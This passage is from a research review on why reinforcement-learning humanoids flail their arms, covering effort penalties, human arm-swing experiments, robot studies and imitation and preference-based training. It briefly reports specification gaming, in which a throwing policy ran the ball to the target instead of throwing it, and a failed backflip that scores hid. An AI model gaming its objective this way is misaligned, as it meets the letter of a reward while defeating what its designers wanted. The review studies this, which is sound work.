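The 80-muscle body's torso also rocked from side to side in walking and running, more strongly than the 90-muscle body's. The cause is uncertain because the two differ in several ways. The 80-muscle body has a rigid connection between pelvis and torso, and its simulator uses simpler models of muscles and foot contact. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that adding arms or a reward for keeping the head steady might reduce the rocking. If arms did reduce it, they would be useful, and training would favor controlling them.

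Removing parts of the reward gave worse results over ten random seeds. The bodies without pain costs had the least human-like leg movements, and only the full effort cost with its adaptive weight reached the lowest muscle activity. Other versions of the reward used a constant effort weight, metabolic energy (an estimate of the energy that muscles burn), or energy per distance travelled. Some of these gave low muscle activity, but all moved the joint angles further from human data.

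### Energy as a guide, and the posture at the start

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards*, got a different result with metabolic energy. Their 75 kg humanoid has 120 muscles, and its reward also has terms for an upright body, a level pelvis, speed, a straight path and survival. They first penalised the rate of energy use at every step. When the policy stopped improving, they switched to penalising energy per distance. This penalty was sparse in the strict sense, because the program calculated it only once, at the end of the episode. After about ten days of training, the humanoid walked stably.

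With only the step-by-step penalty, the humanoid managed four or five steps. With only the end-of-episode penalty, it fell easily, and with no energy term it fell immediately. Penalising squared muscle activations instead of metabolic energy also failed to produce proper walking.

The energy penalty seems to have helped here, although it stopped Yu and colleagues' motor-driven bodies from learning. One possible reason is that random signals to as many as 120 muscles make many of them pull against each other, which an energy penalty discourages from the beginning. Kim and Lee speculate that the penalty steers exploration towards human-like movements. They also gave the reward terms similar magnitudes, so the penalty may have been too small to make standing still more rewarding than moving.

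Kim and Lee disagree with Schumacher and colleagues less than it seems, because both groups found that a single energy measure did poorly on its own. But Schumacher and colleagues obtained gaits without any effort term, whereas Kim and Lee's humanoid could not walk without one. The groups used different bodies and training algorithms, and Kim and Lee show pictures but no numerical comparison with human walking, so it is unclear whose gait was closer to a human's.

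Kim and Lee's clearest result is that the starting posture changed how the humanoid learned to move. When each episode began with both feet on the ground, it learned to jump repeatedly on two feet. When a randomly chosen leg started raised, it learned to walk, because the raised leg comes down in front and makes a first step much easier to discover. The reward was the same, so the jumping looks like a local optimum. An odd arm posture could arise the same way if the hands start in an unusual place, as they may on the benchmark, but Kim and Lee did not vary the arms' starting position.

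In *Bioinspired morphology and task curricula for learning locomotion in bipedal muscle-actuated systems*, Badie, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2025) instead changed the body during training. Their muscle-driven model starts with the proportions of a four-year-old, learns to balance, walk and run in turn, and then switches to an adult body. The child body has lighter legs and a relatively heavy torso, so random muscle signals swing its legs faster and further. In the main experiment, with ten seeds per condition, only the model that started with the child body learned the whole range of speeds. An adult body trained on the same sequence of tasks learned only to stand. A uniformly shrunken adult body also failed, but it succeeded in a later test with more time at each stage.

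The gaits were regular and fairly symmetric, but the knees stayed too straight and the force under the foot had one peak in walking instead of the two seen in people. This comparison uses the three most human-like seeds. The reward was not tuned for effort, and Badie and colleagues think an energy term would make the gait more natural. Their model's upper body is a single rigid piece without arms, so it can't flail under any reward.

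### Cheaper effort on the benchmark

In *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, Jackson and Channon of Keele University instead reduced the penalty for effort. They trained the Humanoid benchmark with a copy of Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy, using 20 runs for each condition. Under the standard reward, most of the walkers moved quickly, but a considerable number shuffled, sliding their feet with small movements.

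Cutting the control cost to a quarter of its original value from step 500 onward in each episode more than doubled the median speed and distance. But the standard and modified runs overlapped a good deal, and a randomly chosen standard run is faster than a randomly chosen modified one about 28% of the time. The best modified gait still shuffled, but its legs crossed in front of each other in a clearer step.

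This effect is surprisingly large because, with the benchmark's published weights and command limits, the cut reduces the penalty by at most about 0.2 points per step, compared with a survival bonus of 5. Either small penalties influence training more than their share of the reward suggests, or the commands in these runs exceeded the limits. The first possibility would weaken the argument that a small arm penalty can't matter.

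Jackson and Channon also tried a balance rule that ended the episode when the torso's centre of mass moved outside a circle around the midpoint between the feet. Setting the radius to 0.75 times the distance from that midpoint to either foot again doubled median speed and distance, but a radius of 0.25 times that distance produced no successful gait. In one of the best gaits under the 0.75 rule, the humanoid dragged itself on one leg while pumping an arm. The researchers say the arm provided momentum, and they had not seen this gait under the standard reward. The balance rule may have made the arm more useful by discouraging leaning, but they did not test the gait with the arm held still.

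They tested the gaits with random noise in the motor commands. At a moderate noise level, the standard gait, the gait trained with a smaller effort penalty and a gait trained with both changes all made wider movements and flailed their limbs more. The arm-pumping gait bent its back a little further and kept pumping its arms. Noise can therefore directly cause flailing, but the arm pumping was part of the learned gait and occurred without noise.

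### Which explanations gain support

Indifference best explains how the arms move in walking. Jiang and colleagues saw arm motion change from seed to seed. The two studies that penalized effort across a body with arms, one by Yu and colleagues and one by Kim and Lee, produced walkers with little or no arm swing. This makes sense if the arms add almost nothing at low speed and using them takes effort. It also counts against the idea that muscles and an effort penalty alone would give a simulated walker a human arm swing.

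Balance is a stronger candidate explanation for arm swing in running. Yu and colleagues' humanoid swung its arms even though its effort penalty was high by the benchmark's standards. The dragging, arm-pumping walker at Keele may be another case.

Local optima explain the odd leg movements better than the odd arm movements. Temporary support, a raised leg at the start and a child's body each led to gaits that ordinary training had missed. These changes made a better gait easier to find without adding a preference for it to the final reward. Some variation remained when more than one gait would work. At high speed, Yu and colleagues' four-legged body trotted or galloped depending on the random seed.

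Fatigue remains almost untested, because these rewards also don't account for earlier effort. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier two-dimensional simulations in which a penalty on peak muscle activity, which resembles a penalty on fatigue, predicted more realistic gaits than a penalty on squared activation. Schumacher and colleagues penalise cubed activity, which also discourages peaks, but their simulated bodies have no arms.

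### Where hand-tuning remained

To get a better gait, researchers usually had to choose some settings themselves. Yu and colleagues set the survival bonus between 4 and 11 and the effort weight between 0.15 and 0.4, depending on the body and speed. They chose torque limits based on how strong each joint seemed, and the humanoid hopped when they greatly increased its leg strength. Later work used learned torque limits for the legs, so researchers no longer had to choose those themselves.

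Schumacher and colleagues used the same cost weights for all four bodies, which is an advance over tuning each one. But they selected those weights by comparing the resulting joint angles with human data, so human movement influenced the reward even though no policy copied a recording. For maximum-speed running, they dropped the effort cost and had to penalise collisions between body parts, because the models crossed their legs, knocked them together and hopped.

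Schumacher and colleagues tried more detailed reward terms for prescribing the rhythm of the hips, holding certain joints near chosen angles, and minimising torso rotation. These terms produced stable gaits, but they prevented the policy from reducing its effort and did not make the movement natural.

Arms may be the exception, since a walker loses little by moving them differently. Jiang and colleagues expected that adding target poses to the reward would greatly improve their humanoid's arm motion, but they left them out to keep the reward simple.

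## What arm swing does in people and robots

The simulations with effort penalties suggest that arm movement hardly matters in walking but may help in running. Experiments on people and robots can help settle this. Some researchers have held the arms still or reversed their swing and measured what changed.

### How swinging legs twist the trunk

As a walking person's right leg swings forward, the left leg moves backward relative to the trunk. Because the legs are on opposite sides of the midline, both movements contribute anticlockwise angular momentum about the vertical axis, seen from above. Unless something balances it, the trunk turns clockwise. The left arm swinging forward and the right arm swinging back both contribute clockwise angular momentum, so the trunk has less to absorb.

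If each limb in a pair has mass $m$, lies a distance $d$ from the midline, and moves at speed $v$ in the opposite direction to the other, the pair's angular momentum is

$$L = 2mdv$$

Suppose each leg has a mass of 12 kg, lies 0.1 metres from the midline and moves at 1 m/s. The legs then have an angular momentum of 2.4 kg·m²/s. Arms of 4 kg each, 0.25 metres from the midline, would cancel all of it by swinging at 1.2 m/s, or half of it at 0.6 m/s. The arms can balance much heavier legs because they are further from the midline.

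The walker can also resist the turn by twisting a foot against the ground, which the leg muscles have to power. The ground's opposing twist, called the vertical ground reaction moment, equals the rate at which the body's total angular momentum about the vertical axis changes. If that angular momentum rises and falls smoothly once per one-second stride, with peak value $L$, the peak moment is $2\pi L$, or about 15 newton-metres with still arms and 7.5 with arms that cancel half. A runner is off the ground for part of each stride, when only the arms and trunk can compensate for the legs.

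### Holding, binding and reversing the arms

Collins, Adamczyk and Kuo (2009), in *Dynamic arm swinging in human walking*, asked whether these benefits justify the effort of swinging the arms. Their model of a walker with free-swinging arms walked without any torque driving its arms or legs. They also measured people walking normally, with their arms bound to their sides, with their arms held still by their own muscles, and with a reversed swing, in which the right arm moves forward with the right leg.

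*Influence of arm swing on cost of transport during walking* (de Graaf, Hubert and colleagues, 2019) reports that, compared with normal walking, binding the arms increased energy use by 7%, holding them still by 12%, and reversing the swing by 26%. The ground reaction moment also increased. *Human-like arm swing strategies in ES–SAC humanoid gait* (Ayyıldız and Polat, 2026) puts the increase Collins and colleagues found at about 63% for fixed arms and more for reversed swing.

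Medical Xpress' *Out on a limb* (2009) reports that reversed swing takes less effort from the shoulder muscles than normal swing. The extra energy must then go elsewhere, most likely to the legs as they resist more twisting. The effort of holding the arms still may partly explain the difference between bound and held arms.

De Graaf and colleagues repeated these conditions and added three levels of exaggerated swing. Twelve people walked on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s, and nine provided usable energy measurements. All figures below are changes from normal walking.

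| Arm movement | Energy, Collins and colleagues | Energy, de Graaf and colleagues | Angular momentum, de Graaf and colleagues | Ground reaction moment, de Graaf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | +7% | +4% | +54% | +21% |
| Held still | +12% | +4% | +57% | +16% |
| Reversed | +26% | +15% | +88% | +54% |
| Slightly exaggerated | Not tested | Slightly lower | −17% | −12% |
| Most exaggerated | Not tested | +17.5% | −8% | −26% |

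The 4% increases in energy were not statistically significant, and neither were the changes for slightly exaggerated swing. The simple calculation above gets the order right but overstates the differences. It predicts that, compared with normal arm swing at 0.6 m/s, holding the arms still would double the body's angular momentum and reversing their swing would triple it.

The most exaggerated swing used about as much extra energy as the reversed one. De Graaf and colleagues explain that gravity has more leverage on a raised arm, while each degree of shoulder movement moves the hand less horizontally. In five of the 12 people, the arms overcompensated and the body's angular momentum changed direction. Others kept their arms in front of them or lost the rhythm between arms and legs. A person can therefore swing their arms vigorously in roughly the right pattern and still walk less efficiently.

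Researchers disagree about whether holding the arms still wastes energy. In *Control and function of arm swing in human walking and running*, Pontzer, Holloway and colleagues (2009) had ten adults walk and run normally and with their arms folded across their chests. They found no difference in energy use, but De Graaf and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which folding the arms raised it by 7.7%. Both experiments had few participants, so an effect of a few percent is hard to measure. The larger increase in energy use from reversed arm swing is better established, since two research groups found it.

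Even a 26% increase in effort would hardly affect the Humanoid benchmark's reward. Suppose a humanoid's control cost is half its maximum, or 0.136 points per step. A 26% increase would subtract another 0.035 points per step, which the humanoid could recover by running 0.028 m/s faster. If arm swing noticeably affects a benchmark humanoid's return, it probably does so by preventing falls or allowing the humanoid to run faster.

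### Arms that swing by themselves

Pontzer and colleagues think that the arms mostly swing passively. The legs turn the pelvis, the pelvis pulls on the trunk and shoulders through springy tissue, and the arms follow out of phase with the legs. They note that even simple physical models develop a human-like arm swing this way, and that faster leg movements automatically produce faster arm movements. They found that the front and back of the deltoid, the large shoulder muscle, contracted at the same time. If the muscle were driving the swing, the two parts should have contracted alternately.

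Passive mechanics may not fully explain arm swing. De Graaf and colleagues cite work in which an arm without muscle activity still swung, but less far and with different timing.

Passive swing is another reason to doubt that flailing can be explained solely by a reward that doesn't depend on arm motion. Mechanics alone should make even a limp arm swing roughly opposite to the legs, so an arm that stays overhead or pumps vigorously probably needs force from the motors or the springs in the joints. But simulated shoulders differ from human ones, so a completely limp humanoid arm might still swing oddly.

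Arms may also help with sideways balance. *The effects of arm swing amplitude and lower-limb asymmetry on gait stability* describes an experiment by Ortega and colleagues in which people used more energy when they walked without arm swing, but external sideways support reduced the increase. The researchers concluded that people need more effort to stay stable when they walk without arm swing. The support might also have resisted twisting, so the experiment does not cleanly separate arm swing's effect on balance from its effect on twisting.

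### Running is less settled

DeepMind's orange figure ran, whereas most of these experiments involve walking. Pontzer and colleagues interpret arm swing as largely passive in running too. *Active Arm Swing During Running Improves Rotational Stability of the Upper Body* argues instead that runners mostly drive their arms actively, and links this to steadier rotation and better energy efficiency. It also cites Arellano and Kram, who found that arm swing helps runners stay stable from side to side despite their narrow steps.

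The energy savings again seem modest. *The metabolic cost of human running* cites an experiment in which running without normal arm swing raised energy use by about 4%. The arms might also help to lift the body, but estimates range from 5–10% of the vertical push to less than 1% of the body's acceleration. None of these results suggests that a runner would fall over without arm swing. People can run with their hands behind their backs, but unlike a simulated policy at the start of training, they have had years of practice.

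### A robot that learned to swing its arms

A real robot learned human-like arm swing without any reward for it. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a policy in simulation for Digit, a 45 kg humanoid with four motorised joints in each arm, without giving it any recorded movement to copy. Digit's right arm swung forward when its left leg lifted, as a person's does. The physical robot then walked outdoors with this policy for a week of full-day tests without falling.

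The reward included terms for minimising energy use, so Radosavovic and colleagues suggest that arm swing may save energy for robots as well. This would fit Collins and colleagues' results, but testing it would require comparing policies trained with and without the energy terms. Radosavovic and colleagues say they tested several arm conditions, including bound, held and reversed arms, but their main text gives no measurements from these tests.

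They also describe the policy as relying on its arms for balance, yet the robot kept walking when they hung a loaded rubbish bag from one arm. The robot may have adjusted its movements to compensate, as they believe, or the arm swing may have been less important than they thought. Locking the arms would have tested this more directly.

Digit learned an ordinary arm swing without an explicit instruction, which is surprising because walkers penalised for effort in earlier simulations barely swung their arms. One possible explanation is that balance mattered more for Digit, since Radosavovic and colleagues varied the terrain and the robot's physical properties during training. Another is that they drew on studies of human walking for the reward and tuned it by trial and error. A researcher who does this may prefer versions that look human, even if no reward term refers to the arms.

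### Rewarding the arms for reducing the twist

Instead of waiting for arm swing to emerge, Lee, Jeon and Kim (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the arms for controlling angular momentum. They used one policy for the legs and another for the arms of a 25 kg humanoid whose arms make up about 23% of its mass. The leg policy earns reward for following the commanded velocity and stepping rhythm. The main reward for the arm policy is

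$$r = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\hat k_z-k_z}{1+|\hat k_z|}\right)^2\right]$$

where $k_z$ is the body's angular momentum about the vertical axis, $\hat k_z$ is its target, and $\sigma$ sets how strict the reward is. When the robot walks straight ahead, the target is essentially zero, so the arms earn the most when they cancel the legs. A second term rewards them for reducing angular momentum about the horizontal axes, which helps after a shove.

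In simulation, the arms and legs largely cancelled each other's angular momentum. Lee and colleagues found that the ground reaction moment over ten steps was lowest with the angular-momentum rewards, higher with fixed arms, and highest with moving arms trained without those rewards. They also applied random torques of up to 15 newton-metres, which the robot with trained arms handled about 23% better than the one with fixed arms.

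This is some of the best evidence that moving arms can be worse than still ones, but it doesn't transfer directly to DeepMind's humanoid. Lee and colleagues' arm policy has its own reward. Without the angular-momentum terms, that reward seems to contain only general terms for regulating the movement, so the policy isn't directly rewarded for helping the robot walk. DeepMind's humanoid had a single policy, which would have earned more reward for an arm movement that prevented a fall.

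Across ten seeds, the separate policies also learned faster and followed the commanded velocity better than a single policy controlling all the joints. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicts between the arm and leg rewards when they are added together. This is related to the credit problem in PPO, where one advantage estimate covers every motor, but their single policy was also trained with arm rewards, which the Humanoid benchmark lacks.

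Lee and colleagues showed the physical robot walking at up to 1.3 m/s with opposite arm swing and climbing stairs without vision. They compared ground moments and responses to shoves only in simulation.

Peng and colleagues used a single policy for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, with the reward term

$$R=-L_{\text{total}}^2-0.4\,(L_{\text{left arm}}-L_{\text{right arm}})^2$$

where each $L$ is angular momentum about the vertical axis. The first part penalises leftover twist. The second looks as if it would discourage the arms from moving in opposite directions, but it does the reverse. An arm moving forward on the left and one moving backward on the right have angular momentum of the same sign, so their difference is small. The penalty is larger when both arms swing forward together. Still arms also avoid it, so only the first part gives the arms a reason to swing.

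In simulation, the angular momentum of the arms was similar in size and opposite in direction to that of the legs, in both walking and running. The reward favours this, so the result shows that the policy learned the coordination, but not that the coordination made the robot faster or steadier. Peng and colleagues did not compare the policy with one trained without the arm term. Their tests on the physical G1 covered standing, walking and the transition between them, but not running.

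### Locked shoulders and reversed swing in simulation

Ayyıldız and Polat compared the arm movements more directly. They used a combination of evolution strategies and SAC to train a simplified simulated humanoid with three motorised joints in each leg and one in each shoulder. Some policies were rewarded for normal arm swing, some were rewarded for reversed swing, and some had their shoulders locked throughout training and testing. Each condition had five seeds. Ayyıldız and Polat trained all the policies on flat ground, then tested them on both flat and rough ground.

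| Measure | Normal swing | Reversed swing | Locked shoulders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on flat ground | 1.54 m/s | 1.62 m/s | 1.01 m/s |
| Distance from the centre line, flat | 0.224 m | 0.228 m | 0.181 m |
| Distance from the centre line, rough | 0.452 m | 0.284 m | 0.329 m |
| Mechanical energy per metre, flat | 546 J | 557 J | 534 J |
| Mechanical energy per metre, rough | 482 J | 554 J | 491 J |

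Reversed swing was 5% faster than normal swing on flat ground but kept to the centre line slightly less well. On rough ground it stayed 37% closer to the line, but the results varied a lot, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. In the paper's abstract, normal swing is the one that tracks better on rough ground, but in the results and conclusion it is reversed swing.

The human pattern of arm swing isn't automatically the best one for a simulated body. Reversed swing uses considerably more energy in people, but in the simulated body it used only 2% more mechanical energy per metre on flat ground, and the policy ran a little faster. So a gait with unusual arm movement can still be competitive. The simulated body's joints and reward both differ from a person's, and mechanical energy is not the same as metabolic energy.

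The large drop in speed with locked shoulders seems to show that the arms are very useful. But the policies with moving arms also had a different reward. For normal swing, it included

$$r_{\text{arm}}=\theta_{\text{right shoulder}}\,\theta_{\text{left hip}}+\theta_{\text{left shoulder}}\,\theta_{\text{right hip}}$$

where each $\theta$ is a joint angle. This term grows when the hips swing further as well as when the shoulders do, so it may have encouraged longer steps. It reached values of up to 1.5, while the speed term was worth about 3.1 at 1.54 m/s. The locked policies did not have it. Some or all of their lower speed could therefore come from the missing reward, and the experiment can't separate this from the missing arm movement.

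### Which flailing movements could help

Some of the odd arm movements can't directly cancel the twist from the legs. An arm pumping straight up and down has no angular momentum about the vertical axis. When both arms swing forward together, their angular momenta about that axis cancel each other. An arm held still overhead turns with the trunk.

These movements could still help in other ways. Pumping one arm changes the body's angular momentum about the horizontal axes and might stop it toppling sideways. Holding the arms out makes the trunk harder to turn. In the example above, moving a 4 kg arm's centre of mass from 0.25 to 0.5 metres from the midline increases the arm's resistance to turning from 0.25 to 1 kg·m². The MetaFilter commenter who compared the humanoid to a child running in "airplane mode" may have been right, although the comparison doesn't show whether the humanoid needed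 the help.

A researcher could start by recording the angular momentum of the arms and legs over many strides, as Lee and colleagues did. If the two usually have the same sign, the arms are adding to the body's twist. Opposite signs mean the arms are reducing it, but a limp arm might do that too, and the reduction may not affect the return.

### The arm-locking test

In the decisive experiment, researchers would lock the arms of a humanoid that already flails and remeasure its speed, falls and return. They would then train new humanoids with locked arms, using the same reward and number of seeds.

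If locking the arms makes no difference even before retraining, the flail wasn't helping the humanoid run. If the humanoid falls at first but those retrained with locked arms run just as well as the original, the original policy depended on the flail, but running did not require it. If the retrained humanoids remain slower or fall more often, arm movement is useful for that body and reward. Even then, an ordinary swing might work as well as the flail, so the researcher would also need to train some humanoids with a small reward for ordinary swing and leave that reward out when scoring them.

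Locking the arms isolates the effect of their movement better than removing them, because removal also makes the body lighter and easier to turn. The locked posture matters too, since arms fixed overhead raise the centre of mass and arms fixed out to the sides make the body harder to turn.

Ayyıldız and Polat came closest to this test by training policies with locked shoulders from the start, but they also changed the reward, and the unlocked arms followed a prescribed pattern instead of flailing. Lee and colleagues compared moving arms with fixed ones but do not say whether they retrained the legs for the fixed-arm version. Neither experiment used the Humanoid benchmark or DeepMind's 2017 humanoid, so it is still unknown whether the orange figure's pumping arm kept it upright.

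## Motion capture and human judgement as sources of style

A researcher doesn't need to know why a humanoid flails to teach it to swing its arms normally. People can supply the style, either by recording human movement for the policy to imitate or by watching clips and choosing the one that looks better. DeepMind was already trying imitation in July 2017. In the announcement of the obstacle-course videos, Heess and colleagues asked how anyone would describe the process of performing a backflip, or even a jump. A companion paper avoided the need for such descriptions by having the policy imitate people.

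### A classifier that scores movement

In the companion paper, Merel and colleagues objected that rewards for human-like movement are very hard to design, and that designers have to start again for every new behaviour. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy's motion from recorded human motion, and used its output as the reward. The technique, generative adversarial imitation learning, repeats three steps:

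1. The policy controls the humanoid for a batch of episodes, and the program saves a description of the motion at each time step.
2. The discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that each description comes from a human recording, and the policy trains on the reward $-\log(1-D)$.
3. The discriminator trains on the new motion and the recordings, so that it separates them better.

The reward is about 0.1 when $D$ is 0.1 and 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9. People don't hold an arm overhead in recordings of ordinary walking, so the discriminator can learn to give a raised arm a low $D$. If the policy then drifts into another odd posture, the next round of discriminator training can penalise that too. A designer writing reward terms by hand would have to notice each fault and add a term for it.

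Motion capture records how a body moves but not the forces that move it. Merel and colleagues therefore had to check that the discriminator could work without motor commands as input, and on a simple planar walker it worked just as well without them. Their humanoid's limb lengths came from one of the recorded people, but its strength was a guess. The recordings also contained physical errors, such as bodies floating above the ground. Even so, the humanoid learned a human-like walk from less than 30 seconds of recorded walking.

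Merel and colleagues first gave the discriminator the humanoid's joint angles, but the arms moved in an unnaturally jerky way, as did the legs to a lesser extent. They suspected that small errors at each joint add up between the torso and the hand. When they replaced the joint angles with the body's velocity and rotation, and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis, the walk improved dramatically. They changed several inputs at once, so the hand positions may not account for all of the improvement, but a learned style reward can evidently fail to control the arms if its inputs describe them badly.

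The same body also learned to run by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward mostly for forward speed. When episodes began in random poses, it learned an "extremely unnatural sideways skip". Starting episodes in recorded human poses helped, but the run was still awkward. Merel and colleagues do not compare the returns of the two gaits, so the skip could have been a local optimum or an equally good solution.

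### Reusing the learned movements

Merel and colleagues wanted movements they could reuse in new tasks. Switching between separately trained policies worked badly, because one policy often left the body in a position that had never occurred in the other's training. They therefore trained a single policy to run straight, veer left or veer right according to an extra input, which changed every five seconds during training. The recordings for all three movements totalled less than ten seconds.

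They then used this policy in three ways. A person steered the humanoid with a keyboard and scored a goal on a simulated football pitch. A second network learned to use a depth map of the track ahead to choose among the three directions, so the humanoid could find its way between walls. They also trained the running policy further on stairs, with a simple reward for forward speed. With the original policy, the humanoid fell quickly on the stairs, but after retraining it could climb and descend them and still run on flat ground.

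The stairs experiment removed the discriminator's reward, and nothing in the new reward favoured human-like movement. The policy started from a human-like run, but with enough further training it could in principle have drifted back towards odd movements.

### Matching a recorded pose

Peng and colleagues used a more direct reward in *DeepMimic*. At each time step, the program compares the simulated body with the matching frame of a recording. The total reward is

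$$r = 0.7\,r_{\text{imitation}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{task}}$$

$$r_{\text{imitation}} = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{hands and feet}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}$$

Each part is at most 1. The pose part is

$$r_{\text{pose}} = \exp\Big[-2\sum_j \Delta_j^2\Big]$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the angle in radians between joint $j$ and its recorded orientation.

This reward penalises odd arm positions far more than the Humanoid benchmark does. If one shoulder is 90 degrees off and every other joint matches the recording, the pose part falls from 1 to 0.007, which removes 45% of the maximum reward per step. The misplaced hand can remove about another 10%. A 30-degree error removes 19% through the pose part alone. On the benchmark, driving all the arm motors at full strength reduces the reward by less than 2% of the survival bonus.

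Peng and colleagues also report that, without motion data, rewards for forward progress or a target speed often produce extra limb movement and asymmetric gaits, and that penalties on effort or impact often bring only modest improvements. They tested this on two tasks by training policies with the imitation reward, the task reward or both, and running each policy 100 times.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
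|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a target with a spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

For the kick, the recording made the task much easier to learn. For the throw, the task-only policy had the highest success rate, but it ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. This is a clearer case of specification gaming than the pumping arm, because the name of the task shows what the designers wanted.

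Another difference from the benchmark is that the humanoid's policy in these experiments outputs target joint angles, which a spring-like controller turns into torques. This alone could make the movement smoother, but the task-only policies used the same controllers and still moved unnaturally, so the recordings must account for much of the difference in style.

A humanoid can fail at a movement and still score well, even when it is rewarded for matching recorded poses. To teach a backflip, Peng and colleagues started episodes at random points in the recording, including in mid-air. When they started every episode at the beginning of the recording instead, the humanoid only made a small backward hop and stayed upright. Its normalised return was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the policy that did the flip, so a researcher looking only at the returns would probably miss the failure.

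### A task reward and a style reward

DeepMimic has to know which frame of the recording the body should match at each moment. That works for one walk or one flip, but it is awkward for a large collection of clips. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors, went back to a discriminator and combined it with a task:

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{style}}$$

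$$r_{\text{style}}=\max\big[0,\ 1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big]$$

Here the discriminator learns to output $D=1$ for recorded motion and $D=-1$ for the policy's motion. The style reward is 1 when $D$ is 1, 0.75 when $D$ is 0, and 0 when $D$ is −1. The discriminator receives only two consecutive moments of motion, so it can reward the policy for moving like the people in the recordings without requiring it to follow any particular clip. The recordings don't specify the task, so the same task can produce an ordinary walk or a zombie's shuffle, depending on which clips the researcher supplies.

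Peng and colleagues report that policies trained with AMP performed the task about as well as policies trained on the task reward alone, but moved in a much more lifelike way. This suggests that the task reward was underspecified, rather than that the policies without motion data were stuck in a poor local optimum. The comparison covers the whole body and does not single out the arms.

In the AMP paper, Peng and colleagues are also fairly sceptical about the alternatives. They say that terms for symmetry, stability and low effort can make movement more realistic, but that someone may have to rebalance them for each task. They add that more realistic muscles can still produce unnatural behaviour, which agrees with the muscle-driven experiments.

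### What DeepMind changed

DeepMind kept using recordings after 2017. In *Hierarchical visuomotor control of humanoids*, Merel, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained low-level controllers in advance and had a higher-level network switch between them, using the view from a camera on the humanoid's body.

By 2022, when DeepMind called its obstacle-course solutions idiosyncratic, it had a more flexible way to use motion capture, called neural probabilistic motor primitives. An encoder compresses the next short stretch of a recorded movement into a few numbers, which DeepMind calls a motor intention. A low-level controller learns to turn this intention and the body's current state into motor commands. For a new task, DeepMind keeps the low-level controller and trains a new high-level policy to choose which intentions to send it.

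This changes exploration as well as style. Random intentions, unlike random torques, already produce coherent movement, so the high-level policy spends its early training trying out recognisable movements. Pumping an arm overhead is harder for the policy to discover if nobody in the recordings moved that way. DeepMind used the method for simulated football and for carrying boxes. It also used recordings of people and dogs to train a small humanoid robot and a four-legged one. DeepMind notes that jittery movement can damage a real robot or drain its battery.

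A low-level controller of this kind does not guarantee natural movement. The AMP paper points out that a high-level policy can send it combinations of numbers that never occurred during its original training, and the resulting movement can look strange. The reward for the new task would not penalise this.

### What viewers preferred

Merel and colleagues admitted in 2017 that they had no objective measure of human-like movement and had to rely on human judgement. Hansen and colleagues collected such judgements systematically in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024).

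"Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers" compares two ways of training a humanoid with 56 motorised joints. TD-MPC2, an existing algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model of how the body moves, learned each task from scratch. Puppeteer, the system the paper introduces, uses the same algorithm at two levels. The lower level learns to follow 836 motion-capture clips. The upper level then learns the task by sending the lower level target positions for the head, hands and feet. In the five tasks that viewers judged, the reward was proportional to forward speed.

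Each of 46 students watched ten pairs of clips, two pairs per task, and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a real human. The table shows the 460 judgements alongside the returns.

| Task | Return | Puppeteer more natural | Equal | TD-MPC2 more natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Comparable | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Hurdles | Comparable | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Walls | Comparable | 89 | 2 | 1 |
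| Gaps | Comparable | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Stairs | TD-MPC2 higher | 86 | 5 | 1 |

Viewers chose Puppeteer 97.6% of the time. The two systems had comparable returns on four of the tasks, so a researcher could learn almost nothing from the return about which humanoid people would find natural. On the stairs, the less natural humanoid had a higher return because it learned to roll up the steps, which was faster than walking.

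Hansen and colleagues write that the preference was especially strong on the stairs, but their counts show it was weakest there. The difference is small, and the preference on the stairs was still overwhelming, at 86 out of 92.

The 460 judgements cover only ten pairs of clips, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose them. Viewers also judged the whole body, so they may have been reacting to a strange arm, a crouched trunk or both. On the hurdles, TD-MPC2's torso was on average about 10 centimetres lower than Puppeteer's, a difference viewers could easily have noticed regardless of the arms.

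### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The students recognised human-like movement without having to define it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already used this ability in a training method, intended to teach behaviours that a person can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate or write down as a formula.

In their method, a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A network learns a reward $\hat r$ that predicts these choices:

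$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over the two clips. A difference of 2 between the sums, for example, means that the person should choose the higher-scoring clip about 88% of the time. The policy trains on the learned reward while the person continues to compare new clips. The program mostly asks about pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagree.

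Christiano and colleagues used human judgement to teach backflips to Hopper, a simulated body with one leg. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* puts the feedback at 900 bits, about as much data as one sentence of plain text. Another simulated body learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

The learned reward can also improve on a handwritten one. On the four-legged Ant benchmark, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which the body stood upright. The benchmark's own reward contained an upright bonus, but the human feedback worked better. (This was a single run, so it may partly have been luck.)

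Human viewers can't see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from the standard benchmark reward functions. A researcher who wants a natural gait that uses little torque may therefore need a torque penalty as well as human feedback.

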